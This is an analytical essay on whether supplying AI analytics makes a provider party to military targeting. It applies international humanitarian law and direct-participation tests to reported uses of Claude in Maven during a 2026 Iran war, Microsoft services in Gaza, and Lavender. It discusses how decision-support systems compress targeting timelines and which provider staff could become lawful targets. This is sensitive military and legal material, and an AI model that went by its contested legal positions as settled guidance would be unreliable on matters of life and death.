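# When supplying analytics makes an AI provider party to targeting

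## What "party to targeting" can mean in law and in ethics

Targeting is the process by which an armed force finds possible targets, checks what they are, chooses among them and attacks. Militaries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort through intercepts, images and reports and to suggest what to strike, and private companies build and maintain most of the tools. In *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) list reports of such use in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela. Companies have made and serviced weapons for centuries, but Bruun and Bo expect the AI industry's role to grow more complicated, because many AI products need constant monitoring and updating during use, and a military that does not fully understand a system will rely on the supplier's advice.

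Whether supplying analytics makes a company a party to targeting became a practical question in March 2026. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February. On 1 March Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and on 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared eighteen American technology companies "legitimate targets", including Microsoft, Google and Palantir, whose Maven software the US military uses to find targets. Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon recounts the episode in Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026). The Guards justified the declaration by calling these firms the "main element in designing and tracking assassination targets". They told employees to evacuate and people living within a kilometre to seek safety.

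The declaration assumed that each company, as a whole, had either joined the war or stayed out of it, but international law does not classify companies this way. "Party to targeting" is an everyday phrase that no treaty defines, and people who use it may have any of five questions in mind. The table lists these questions for a provider, meaning a company that develops a general-purpose AI model or offers access to one.

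| Question | Subject of the judgement | What follows from a yes |
|---|---|---|
| May the enemy attack the provider's staff? | One person, at the time of the attack | Enemy forces may aim at that person while the participation lasts |
| May the enemy attack the provider's property? | One object, such as a building or a server hall | Enemy forces may aim at that object, within limits on the harm to civilians |
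| Did anyone at the provider commit a crime? | A person; under some national laws, also the company | Prosecution and, on conviction, punishment |
| Does a court have power over the case? | A particular court and a particular defendant: a person, a company or a state | The case can go ahead; guilt remains open |
| Is anyone morally to blame? | A person or, on many views, a company or a state | Blame, and reasons to stop, explain or make amends |

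The Guards' declaration is most clearly wrong about the company as a whole, which does not appear in the first two rows. States have charged the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) with spreading knowledge of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how armed conflicts are fought and whom it protects. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, technology companies and their employees are protected against attack by default, but they can lose that protection through particular activities of the staff or uses of the property. A military objective is roughly an object whose use helps the enemy's war effort and whose destruction would bring a definite advantage. One server hall can therefore become a military objective while the head office keeps its protection.

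The first two rows also differ from the third in kind, because losing protection from attack is not a punishment. An enemy commander decides before the attack, on the information available, whether a person may be targeted, and the person gets no hearing. The decision turns on what the person is doing, and a conscript who hates the war is as lawful a target as a volunteer. A criminal court judges a finished act, hears a defence, and must find a guilty mind to convict. So a person can be a lawful target without having done anything wrong, and a person guilty of a crime can still be protected from attack.

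### When the law of war applies, and to whom

IHL applies, with a few peacetime exceptions, only where there is an armed conflict. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 do not define that term, so courts have since defined it. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) explains that any resort to armed force between states is enough, even a minor skirmish, and neither side has to declare a war or admit to one. Fighting that involves a non-state armed group is an armed conflict only if the group is organised and the violence is intense. Tribunals judge intensity by factors such as the number and length of clashes, the calibre of the munitions and how many civilians have fled.

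Private persons who do not act on behalf of a state cannot start a conflict between states, and selling or donating military equipment to a warring side does not start one either. A contract for AI software is even less likely to do so. International humanitarian law (IHL) binds both sides regardless of who began the fighting or why, so a provider still has to consider it when its customer is the one defending itself. A separate body of law, built on the United Nations Charter, governs whether a state may go to war at all.

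A party to a conflict is one of the entities doing the fighting, and most duties under IHL fall on parties. The Chatham House paper *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law* (Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne, 2024) sets out who can be one. In a war between states, only states can in principle be parties, with exceptions for international organisations and some national liberation movements. In a conflict with an armed group, any entity can be a party if it is organised enough to conduct intensive collective violence and to apply at least the basic rules of IHL. The paper says this includes "potentially certain corporations".

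A private military company with its own troops might qualify as a party to a conflict, but a software supplier normally would not. A supplier has a headquarters, internal discipline and people who can sign agreements, all of which are among the ICRC's signs of organisation. But it has no armed units and lacks the capacity to conduct violence itself, which Wentker and colleagues treat as a requirement. Party status depends on an entity's own acts, so an enemy cannot confer it by announcement, and the Guards' list did not make eighteen firms parties to the war.

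The harder disputes are about states that help other states. Wentker and colleagues propose that a helper becomes a party alongside the state it helps if its acts are directly related to the hostilities and the two states cooperate or coordinate against a common enemy. In a reply to commentators on his book, also titled *Party Status to Armed Conflict in International Law*, Wentker applies this to AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and make recommendations while a human formally decides. He argues that giving such a system to an ally is like supplying any other tool, because only the system's use harms the enemy. But if the state keeps operating the system and passes on targeting data for specific operations, in his view this is like sharing intelligence and can be part of the targeting itself.

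It is disputed whether sharing intelligence is enough to make a state a party to a war. According to the Lieber Institute's *Joining in Wars*, published at the US military academy at West Point, locating and verifying a target is already part of the operation against it, so a state that does this for a partner has a direct connection to the hostilities. IRSEM's *Co-belligerency*, from a French defence research institute, lists providing intelligence, along with financing, equipping and training, among the kinds of help that do not by themselves make a state a party. The two positions may be closer than they seem, since "intelligence" covers anything from a general briefing to the coordinates of one launcher, and the first position concerns only the coordinates. According to IRSEM, citizens who take part in the fighting in a personal capacity also do not bring their state into the war.

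None of this transfers the decision to strike from the armed force to its supplier. Wentker argues that soldiers who carry out what a system suggests are responsible for that decision, and that the conduct is attributable to their state even if they let the system act alone. But IHL can still bind the supplier's staff. According to the ICRC's *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024), it directly binds every individual whose activities have a sufficient connection to an armed conflict. Employees, managers and the company itself can also face criminal or civil liability, mostly under national law, including for complicity in what others do. These duties and liabilities can exist even if the company is not a party to the conflict.

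### Civilians, combatants and the rules on attack

The Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work, explains that IHL divides people into two mutually exclusive categories, civilians and combatants. Combatants are, roughly, the members of a warring state's armed forces. They may fight, and the enemy may attack them at nearly any time, even when they are asleep. Everyone else is a civilian, including nearly all of a provider's staff. A civilian who supports the war by paying taxes, cheering the army on or writing accounting software for it keeps full protection.

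Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities." Most of the argument about technology workers concerns this exception. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation, concerning the harm, the causal link and the connection to the conflict, and all three must be met. The exception may come to matter for more people. Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *From hackers to tech companies*, expect that defence strategies which mobilise the "whole of society" could make civilian involvement more direct and more widespread.

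By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States and Iran had signed without ratifying and Israel had never signed. The Protocol's central rules still bind those three states as customary law, which comes from the general practice of states and does not depend on signature. Lawyers disagree about which of its more detailed rules have become customary law.

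Three of the basic rules concern attacks, which Additional Protocol I of 1977 defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. One of these rules is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. An armed force breaks this rule by aiming at civilians or by firing at an area without aiming at a particular military objective.

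Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Commanders must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The comparison uses what they could foresee beforehand, so a strike that kills civilians may be lawful and one that kills nobody may be unlawful. Anyone investigating a provider therefore needs more than a civilian death linked to its AI analysis to prove a crime.

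Under Article 57's rule on precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. AI strains this rule most because its main appeal is speed, and verification takes time. The ICRC warns that military AI could quicken the pace of warfare, and that decision-support systems can be unreliable while their users trust them too much.

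The planners and commanders carry these duties, and a provider's engineers are usually neither. An engineer who sits with the planners and helps decide what to hit has a weaker claim to fall outside them. The duty of legal review falls on the state. Under Article 36, a state that develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use, and the article places no matching duty on the supplier.

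### An analyst and an executive

Suppose an analyst employed by the provider works in a military operations room. She runs a model over drone footage, finds an enemy artillery battery in an empty field and passes the coordinates to the crew about to fire. The ICRC's guidance gives the transmission of tactical intelligence to attacking forces as an example of direct participation, so she may well lose her protection from attack while she does this work. But she has committed no war crime, because the battery was a military objective and no civilians were near it. Without a crime, she cannot be an accomplice to one. If the enemy captured her, its courts might still try her under their own domestic law on a different charge, fighting as a civilian.

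An AI provider's chief executive works in a country far from any war. He learns from detailed and credible reports that a military customer is using the company's system to pick out civilians for attack, yet he renews the contract and has the system tuned to the customer's wishes. If those attacks were war crimes, and if his help and state of mind meet the legal tests for complicity, he is an accomplice. He is still not a lawful target, because signing a contract adds to an army's general capacity and is not part of a specific operation. The lawful response is to put him on trial, if a court has jurisdiction over him.

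Where the analyst works can also affect whether an attack on her is lawful. Keskin Kalyon limits her argument about Palantir's employees to those in states that are already parties to the conflict. If the analyst did the same work from a neutral country, an attack on her there would also have to comply with the rules on when one state may use force on another's territory.

The legal answers do not settle the moral question either. The analyst's strike was lawful whichever side started the war, because IHL does not consider who started it. But people may blame her for helping her side win if they think it is waging a war of conquest, or thank her for the same coordinates if they think it is repelling an invasion.

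## How commercial AI models reach targeting decisions

The analyst in the previous section passed coordinates straight to the crew that fired. A commercial AI model's output usually goes through other organisations' software and staff before it reaches anyone who fires a weapon, and the legal tests depend heavily on how far removed the model is from the weapon.

Up to four organisations control a commercial AI model between its training and its use in targeting. The provider trains it, and a cloud host runs it on its own servers. An integrator builds it into a military platform, as Palantir does with the Maven Smart System. The armed force supplies the data, writes the requests and decides what to do with the answers. One company can hold two of these roles. Microsoft, for example, sells both AI services and the servers they run on.

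### One recommendation, step by step

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several states' targeting doctrines into four phases. An armed force sets its goals, identifies targets and the means to attack them, carries out the attack, and assesses the result. The phases often overlap and repeat. Autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without a human, operate only in the attack phase, while decision-support systems can contribute to several phases.

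Suppose the target is a missile launcher on a truck, parked near a town. Drones film the road, satellites photograph the town and antennas pick up phone calls. The armed force owns or hires these sensors. A general-purpose model has little to do at this stage, but armies want one later because the sensors collect so much material. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a count of 179 data sources feeding Maven in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

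In one intercepted call, a driver mentions where he will sleep. One model transcribes the call, a second translates the transcript, and a third may summarize an hour of talk in three lines. General-purpose models do this well, and the work differs little from what they do for a bank. On a commercial cloud, the host and the AI provider run the machines, while the armed force decides which recordings to process. A mistranslation can pass unnoticed through later stages of analysis, because the analysts there read fluent text and may never hear the recording.

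Fusion combines these pieces into one picture. In Maven, computer-vision models trained to find particular objects in images put a yellow box around a potential target in the drone video, and the platform shows it on a map with the other sources. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Large language models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, were added later. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the US agency for satellite intelligence, said they can process thousands of vision-model detections and find patterns across time. Maven's users access them through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, so Palantir, as the integrator, largely determines which data and tools the models can work with.

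Nomination proposes the launcher as a target, and ranking places it above or below the others. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can use Maven, combined with the Claude language model, to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Another function compares the units that could strike, by distance, fuel and time. The officer who picks the criteria, the integrator that connects the model to the data and the provider that trained it all influence the order of the list, though the provider is the least likely of the three to know that the list exists.

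People then review the proposal. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*'s description of the American process. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. A language model can influence the review by drafting the summary that a reviewer reads. But the armed force decides who reviews, for how long, and with what other evidence. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target.

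If the commander approves, a user can order the strike from the same screen. The armed force controls the crew and the weapon, and the language model has no part in the firing. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk of decision-support systems indirect because a false identification does harm only if people act on it.

After a strike, the system can use the damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare. The armed force controls this step too, but the software's assessment of one strike now helps determine the next. If the software wrongly classifies the launcher as intact, the site may go back on the list, and a second missile may fall near the town.

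### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to military users, at first mainly to search drone video. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In late 2024, Palantir announced that it would offer Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, on classified networks. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models there. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of Claude.

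Named officials have confirmed that US forces were using Anthropic's products in the war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month to start moving off the products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On his timetable, Claude stayed in use through the first 38 days of the war, the period for which the White House later published strike figures. But a Marine Corps colonel told the defence publisher Janes on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

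CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets over 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Foreign Policy In Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the total at 13,500 strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them. The White House called every target a legitimate military one, but Klare notes that *The New York Times* and other outlets reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. Airwars, which records civilian harm, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, contrast that figure with the claims of precision. None of these totals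 shows how many strikes a language model influenced.

Claude's role in Maven is disputed. The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that Maven "powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and issued precise coordinates. Defense One disagrees, noting that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment predate large language models. Citing Joshi, it reports that Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps the other modules work together. Scientific American likewise describes Claude as summarising information, with no ability to pull a trigger.

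Both accounts could be true, since the Post's sentence is about Maven and Claude combined, and an interface that takes an officer's question, calls other modules and returns a ranked list would fit either one. Whether Claude itself ranks targets may also vary between units. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe a tool that lets users build their own functions on top of a language model without writing code. An investigator would therefore need the records of the particular headquarters to know whether Claude ranked a particular target. The claim that Claude was part of a system that ranked targets is well supported by public evidence, but the claim that Claude chose the targets is not.

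Outsiders can establish little about AI's role even in the worst known strike of the campaign. On 28 February an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of the military base next door. It was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Klare, summarising a preliminary military assessment, writes that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also quotes officials who told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and he concludes that AI's role is unclear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played (Stan 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

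The Pentagon has since stopped using Claude in Maven, after a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that Maven's users had since tried OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Palantir's technology chief also said that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models, and that the change had not hindered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Iran was still accusing the United States of using Maven and Claude in late November (International Business Times, 2026, *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War*). The charge is plausible for the spring, but an investigator would have to look at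 a different provider for any strike after the summer.

### Microsoft services and Lavender in Gaza

In Israel, the best-documented commercial contribution comes earlier in the chain. An Associated Press investigation found that the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*). Analysts could then cross-check the results with the military's own AI targeting systems. The military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

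Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it had sold the Israeli military software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. It had also given the military "special access" beyond the terms of its commercial agreements, and had provided limited emergency support to help find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. A review by the company and an outside firm found no evidence to date that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza.

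This finding is weaker than it sounds. In the same statement, Microsoft conceded that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and it did not say whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military. It is unclear whether Microsoft would count translating a call that later leads to a strike as using its technology to target someone. The hostage work is also not clearly separate from the fighting. A June 2024 raid freed four hostages and killed at least 274 Palestinians, although the Associated Press does not connect Microsoft's help with that raid. Microsoft later withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit.

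Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the reports that Shoker and Dorsey summarise, some soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Lavender was by these accounts the military's own system, so the reports are evidence of how officers may treat a machine-made list but do not implicate the provider of a general-purpose model. To connect such a provider with Lavender, an investigator would have to show that commercially processed material went into the list.

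### The Airwars study of Somalia

Maven's defenders expect better data to make strikes more precise. When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about civilian deaths, a spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war. Somalia allows a rough test because the date Maven's vision models arrived there is known. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, compares the alleged American strikes that Airwars recorded in Somalia in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. The date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

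Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of alleged strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven before Maven to more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a rise of about a third in deaths per strike, to 0.52. These figures don't support the hope that AI made individual strikes safer, though a modest change in such small numbers could have many causes.

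The study cannot show that Maven caused either change. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so Shabibi compares two periods rather than strikes with and without Maven. The rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could then approve strikes. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* reports that Amnesty International counted 34 strikes between the declaration and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined. The surge began about eight months before Maven arrived. US Africa Command disputed the civilian deaths that Amnesty reported and argued that the armed group al-Shabaab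 had an interest in inventing them.

The Somalia case is also weak evidence about language models, because the software used there was early computer vision. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, but she does not tie that figure to Somalia.

Shabibi's account of a single attack is better evidence of how AI output can lead to a strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

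### How long a reviewer has

One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Armies do not rely on a single reviewer, and each additional person reviewing around the clock adds another 86 seconds per target.

| Reviewers on duty around the clock | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
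| 1,000 | 24 hours |

CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If each cell worked in two twelve-hour shifts and everyone on duty reviewed targets, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would leave the small cell about 14 minutes of staff time per target and the large one 24 hours. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour. The staffing comparison cannot confirm this, because it measures output, not how often reviewers caught mistakes.

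The averages also hide bottlenecks. If a lawyer must review every target and five lawyers are on duty, each target gets seven minutes of legal review, however many analysts are working. If one commander must personally approve every target on the day, the time per target falls back to 86 seconds.

Reviewers may have had more time than the pace of the first day in Iran suggests. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets before a war, and the Post's sources describe Maven suggesting targets during planning. Reviewers may have spent hours on a building weeks before the first strike. The rate also fell. Shoker and Dorsey's figure of roughly 1,000 targets a day matches the opening, but 13,000 targets in 38 days average about 340 a day, or four minutes each for a single reviewer working around the clock. Pressure on reviewers probably matters most for targets that appear during the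 fighting, which nobody could study in advance.

Judging by the Gaza figures, very short reviews seem to be partly a choice, since the length of the list does not by itself require them. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Ten people working eight-hour days could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in 77 days, though a commander may have reasons not to wait that long.

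More review time helps only if the reviewer can consult something other than the software's summary. In Minab, an extra hour with the outdated database would have changed nothing, but checking recent satellite images or the school's public website might have changed the outcome.

### Facts to collect before judging

An investigator who asks only whether a company's AI "was involved" will learn almost nothing of legal use. These four questions do more.

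1. Who adapted the model? A provider may sell the armed force the same model as everyone else, or train a special version, loosen its refusals or write instructions for a military task. Contracts and version records usually show which.

2. Who sees the prompts and outputs? A provider that runs the service on its own systems may hold logs of every request. In a court filing that Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes, Anthropic argued that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. Microsoft, as its statement shows, may be able to see part of a customer's use and not the rest.

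3. Who gives support during operations? Support tickets, travel records and shift rosters can show whether a provider's engineer answered a general question about an error message or helped with a specific attack. Microsoft approved some emergency requests and refused others, so someone there knew at least roughly what the customer wanted.

4. Who can switch it off? An Anthropic executive, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told a court that the company "does not have the access required to disable the technology", according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). The Pentagon, by contrast, could replace Claude with other models, though it needed months. A provider without a technical switch may still be able to refuse an update or a renewal.

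Anthropic's statements come from a lawsuit in which the Pentagon had treated the company as a possible saboteur, and having no control helped its case. The statements may well be accurate, but an investigator should check them against the system's design. Every answer should also specify the date and the step in the targeting chain it covers, because the model in Maven changed within a single year, and translating a call is very different from supplying coordinates.

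### Six standard cases

The cases below vary these facts. All of them assume an armed conflict and a provider that is a private company.

- Case A: The provider publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. An armed force does so and uses it in targeting. The provider has no contact with the force and does not know.

- Case B: A defence ministry buys ordinary commercial access, on the same terms as other customers, and uses the model to summarise intercepted calls. Such a customer need not be friendly to the provider's home state: Anthropic revealed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

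- Case C: The provider adapts its model for a government's classified networks. An integrator builds it into a platform where officers use it to rank targets, and the provider cannot see the requests or the rankings.

- Case D: The system is the one in case C, but during a campaign the provider sends an engineer to military headquarters. She tunes it there so that it ranks targets better in the current fighting.

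- Case E: The provider's own staff run the analysis. They receive the intelligence, locate the target and deliver its coordinates to the force that will attack it.

- Case F: The arrangement is again that of case C. Credible and specific reports then reach the provider's management that the customer is using the system in unlawful strikes, and management renews the contract anyway.

| Case | Who adapted the model | Who sees prompts and outputs | Who supports operations | Who can switch it off |
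|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The armed force, if anyone | The armed force | The armed force | The armed force |
| B | Nobody | The ministry, and the provider if it keeps logs | The provider's ordinary help desk | The ministry or the provider |
| C | The provider, before delivery | The armed force and perhaps the integrator | The integrator | The armed force or the integrator |
| D | The provider, before and during the campaign | The armed force and, in part, the provider's engineer | The provider's engineer and the integrator | The armed force or the integrator |
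| E | The provider | The provider's staff | The provider's staff | The provider |
| F | The provider, before delivery | The armed force and perhaps the integrator | The integrator | The armed force or the integrator; the provider could have refused to renew |

Real arrangements do not always fit one row. Claude's use in Maven is closest to case C, if Anthropic's account of its access is right. Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military at first resembled case B, but its emergency support moved them partway towards case D. How far they moved depends on what Microsoft's staff did in response to each request they approved.

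## When a provider's staff take a direct part in hostilities

An enemy may attack a provider's civilian engineers, support staff or analysts while they take a direct part in hostilities, because Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I removes their protection for that time. The Supreme Court of Israel has accepted this rule, including the time limit, as customary law. But the states that wrote the rule did not define "direct part".

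Most lawyers start from *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, non-binding guidance that Nils Melzer wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2009. About forty experts advised on it over several years and disagreed so sharply that many asked the ICRC to remove their names. One of them, the international lawyer Michael Schmitt, set out his objections in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2010. The ICRC published the text as its own view alone. Courts, military manuals and United Nations bodies have still relied on it, according to *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a joint report of the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a law institute.

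### The three criteria

The ICRC applies its criteria to specific acts, never to jobs or employers, and an act must meet all three.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects from attack. The harm need not actually happen, and military harm need not involve violence. Clearing the enemy's mines, tapping its high command's telephones and transmitting tactical targeting information for an attack all qualify. The experts discussed a civilian woman who repeatedly peeked into a building where soldiers had taken cover, to show the attackers where they were. Although she never touched a weapon, the information she passed on was directly relevant to a concrete military operation.

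Targeting analysis easily meets this criterion. Schmitt thinks the criterion should be wider, because the guidance leaves out acts that only strengthen one's own side, and a commander may worry as much about the enemy growing stronger as about his own force growing weaker. If he is right, an engineer whose software keeps her own army's trucks running would also meet it, and nearly every case would depend on the other two criteria.

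Most cases about AI staff will depend on the criterion of direct causation. The ICRC requires that the act bring about the harm in "one causal step". Work that only builds up or maintains an army's capacity to do harm does not meet this test, and the ICRC gives scientific research, weapons design, arms production, finance, fuel and electricity as examples. Whether a contribution is indispensable does not determine whether it is direct. An army cannot fight without food, yet the people who supply it take only an indirect part. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the others could have managed without him. An unbroken chain of events leading to the harm is not enough either. On the ICRC's view, a person who assembles a roadside bomb in a workshop takes an indirect part, and the person who plants it takes a direct one.

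The one-step test alone would cover few people besides those who fire weapons. The guidance therefore also includes acts that form an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that directly causes the harm. A drone strike may need someone to fly the aircraft, someone to illuminate the target, a crew collecting data, a radio operator and a commander. All of them take a direct part, though few would cause any harm alone. The ICRC's other examples include identifying and marking targets, analysing tactical intelligence and sending it to attacking forces, and instructing troops for a specific operation.

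A truck driver who brings ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly takes a direct part in hostilities. If he drives the same ammunition from the factory to a port, he does not, because nobody has yet assigned it to a particular operation. In that case the enemy may still attack the truck, but must count his likely death as harm to a civilian.

The third criterion, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be designed to support one side by harming the other. Stealing army equipment to sell it doesn't meet this criterion, because the theft harms the army but isn't meant to support its enemy. The ICRC looks at the purpose of the act and mostly ignores the person's state of mind, so even a civilian whom soldiers force to take part can lose protection. Work on a military targeting contract will normally meet the criterion, unless staff have no idea what they are working on.

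### How direct is direct?

Of Schmitt's objections to the guidance, the one about causation matters most for AI staff. According to him, the experts agreed that the link between act and harm should be fairly direct, but nobody at the meetings proposed limiting it to a single step. In his counterexample, which could describe an AI-assisted headquarters, a civilian reports enemy troop movements to an intelligence fusion centre. The centre studies the report and passes its analysis to a planning cell, which may watch the troops and strike only when they look vulnerable. Although several steps separate the report from the attack, Schmitt has no doubt that the civilian took a direct part.

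During the consultations, he had proposed measuring instead how critical the act is "to the direct application of violence against the enemy". He also defends treating some bomb-makers as direct participants. He argues that a roadside bomb built near the battlefield will probably go off nearby and soon, so its maker resembles a lookout more than a worker in a distant munitions plant. All the experts agreed that the plant worker takes only an indirect part.

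Suppose an engineer spends a week training a targeting model to tell missile launchers from fuel trucks. The army installs her update, and over the next month it hits forty launchers that the old version would have missed. Under the guidance she keeps her protection, because she improved a capacity and nobody had planned any of the forty strikes when she did the work. The answer under Schmitt's test is unclear. Her update was critical to all forty strikes, and an update delivered overnight during a campaign somewhat resembles a bomb made in a workshop behind the lines. But she also resembles a munitions worker, whom Schmitt does not consider a direct participant.

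Melzer replied that such a test invites attackers to apply it in their own favour. Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, whose Völkerrechtsblog article reports his reply, adds that any specialist with critical skills at a firm vital to a state's targeting could then become a target. Schmitt applied such reasoning to Operation Rising Lion, arguing that the Iranian nuclear scientists Israel attacked might count as direct participants because some weapons matter far more than others. Even some of the ICRC's experts had hesitated over whether the nuclear scientists of the Second World War were direct participants.

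The objection is especially strong for AI. An enemy cannot measure how critical one engineer's update was, so it would have to rely on its beliefs about the product, and vendors advertise their products as decisive. The enemy would then hold Maven's reputation for multiplying the number of targets against the people who work on it. The integral-part test at least depends on what a particular person did for a particular operation, which an enemy might learn from an intercepted message or a captured log.

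Schmitt's argument is stronger for intelligence work, where "one causal step" describes very badly how armies operate. He allows that the phrase may just be poor drafting, since the guidance's own integral-part test would cover much of his fusion centre. The remaining dispute is about information that nobody has yet connected to an attack. Kubo Mačák, in *Will the centre hold?* (2023), notes that France and Germany limit their statements on the point to tactical information for an attack, and he favours that narrow line. The experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, went further. They thought a civilian who gathers information on enemy operations by cyber means and passes it to his own army is unambiguously taking a direct part in hostilities. A provider's employee who runs a fusion tool all day, on material that may or may not lead to a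 strike, would be a lawful target under the Tallinn experts' view but often not under the narrower one.

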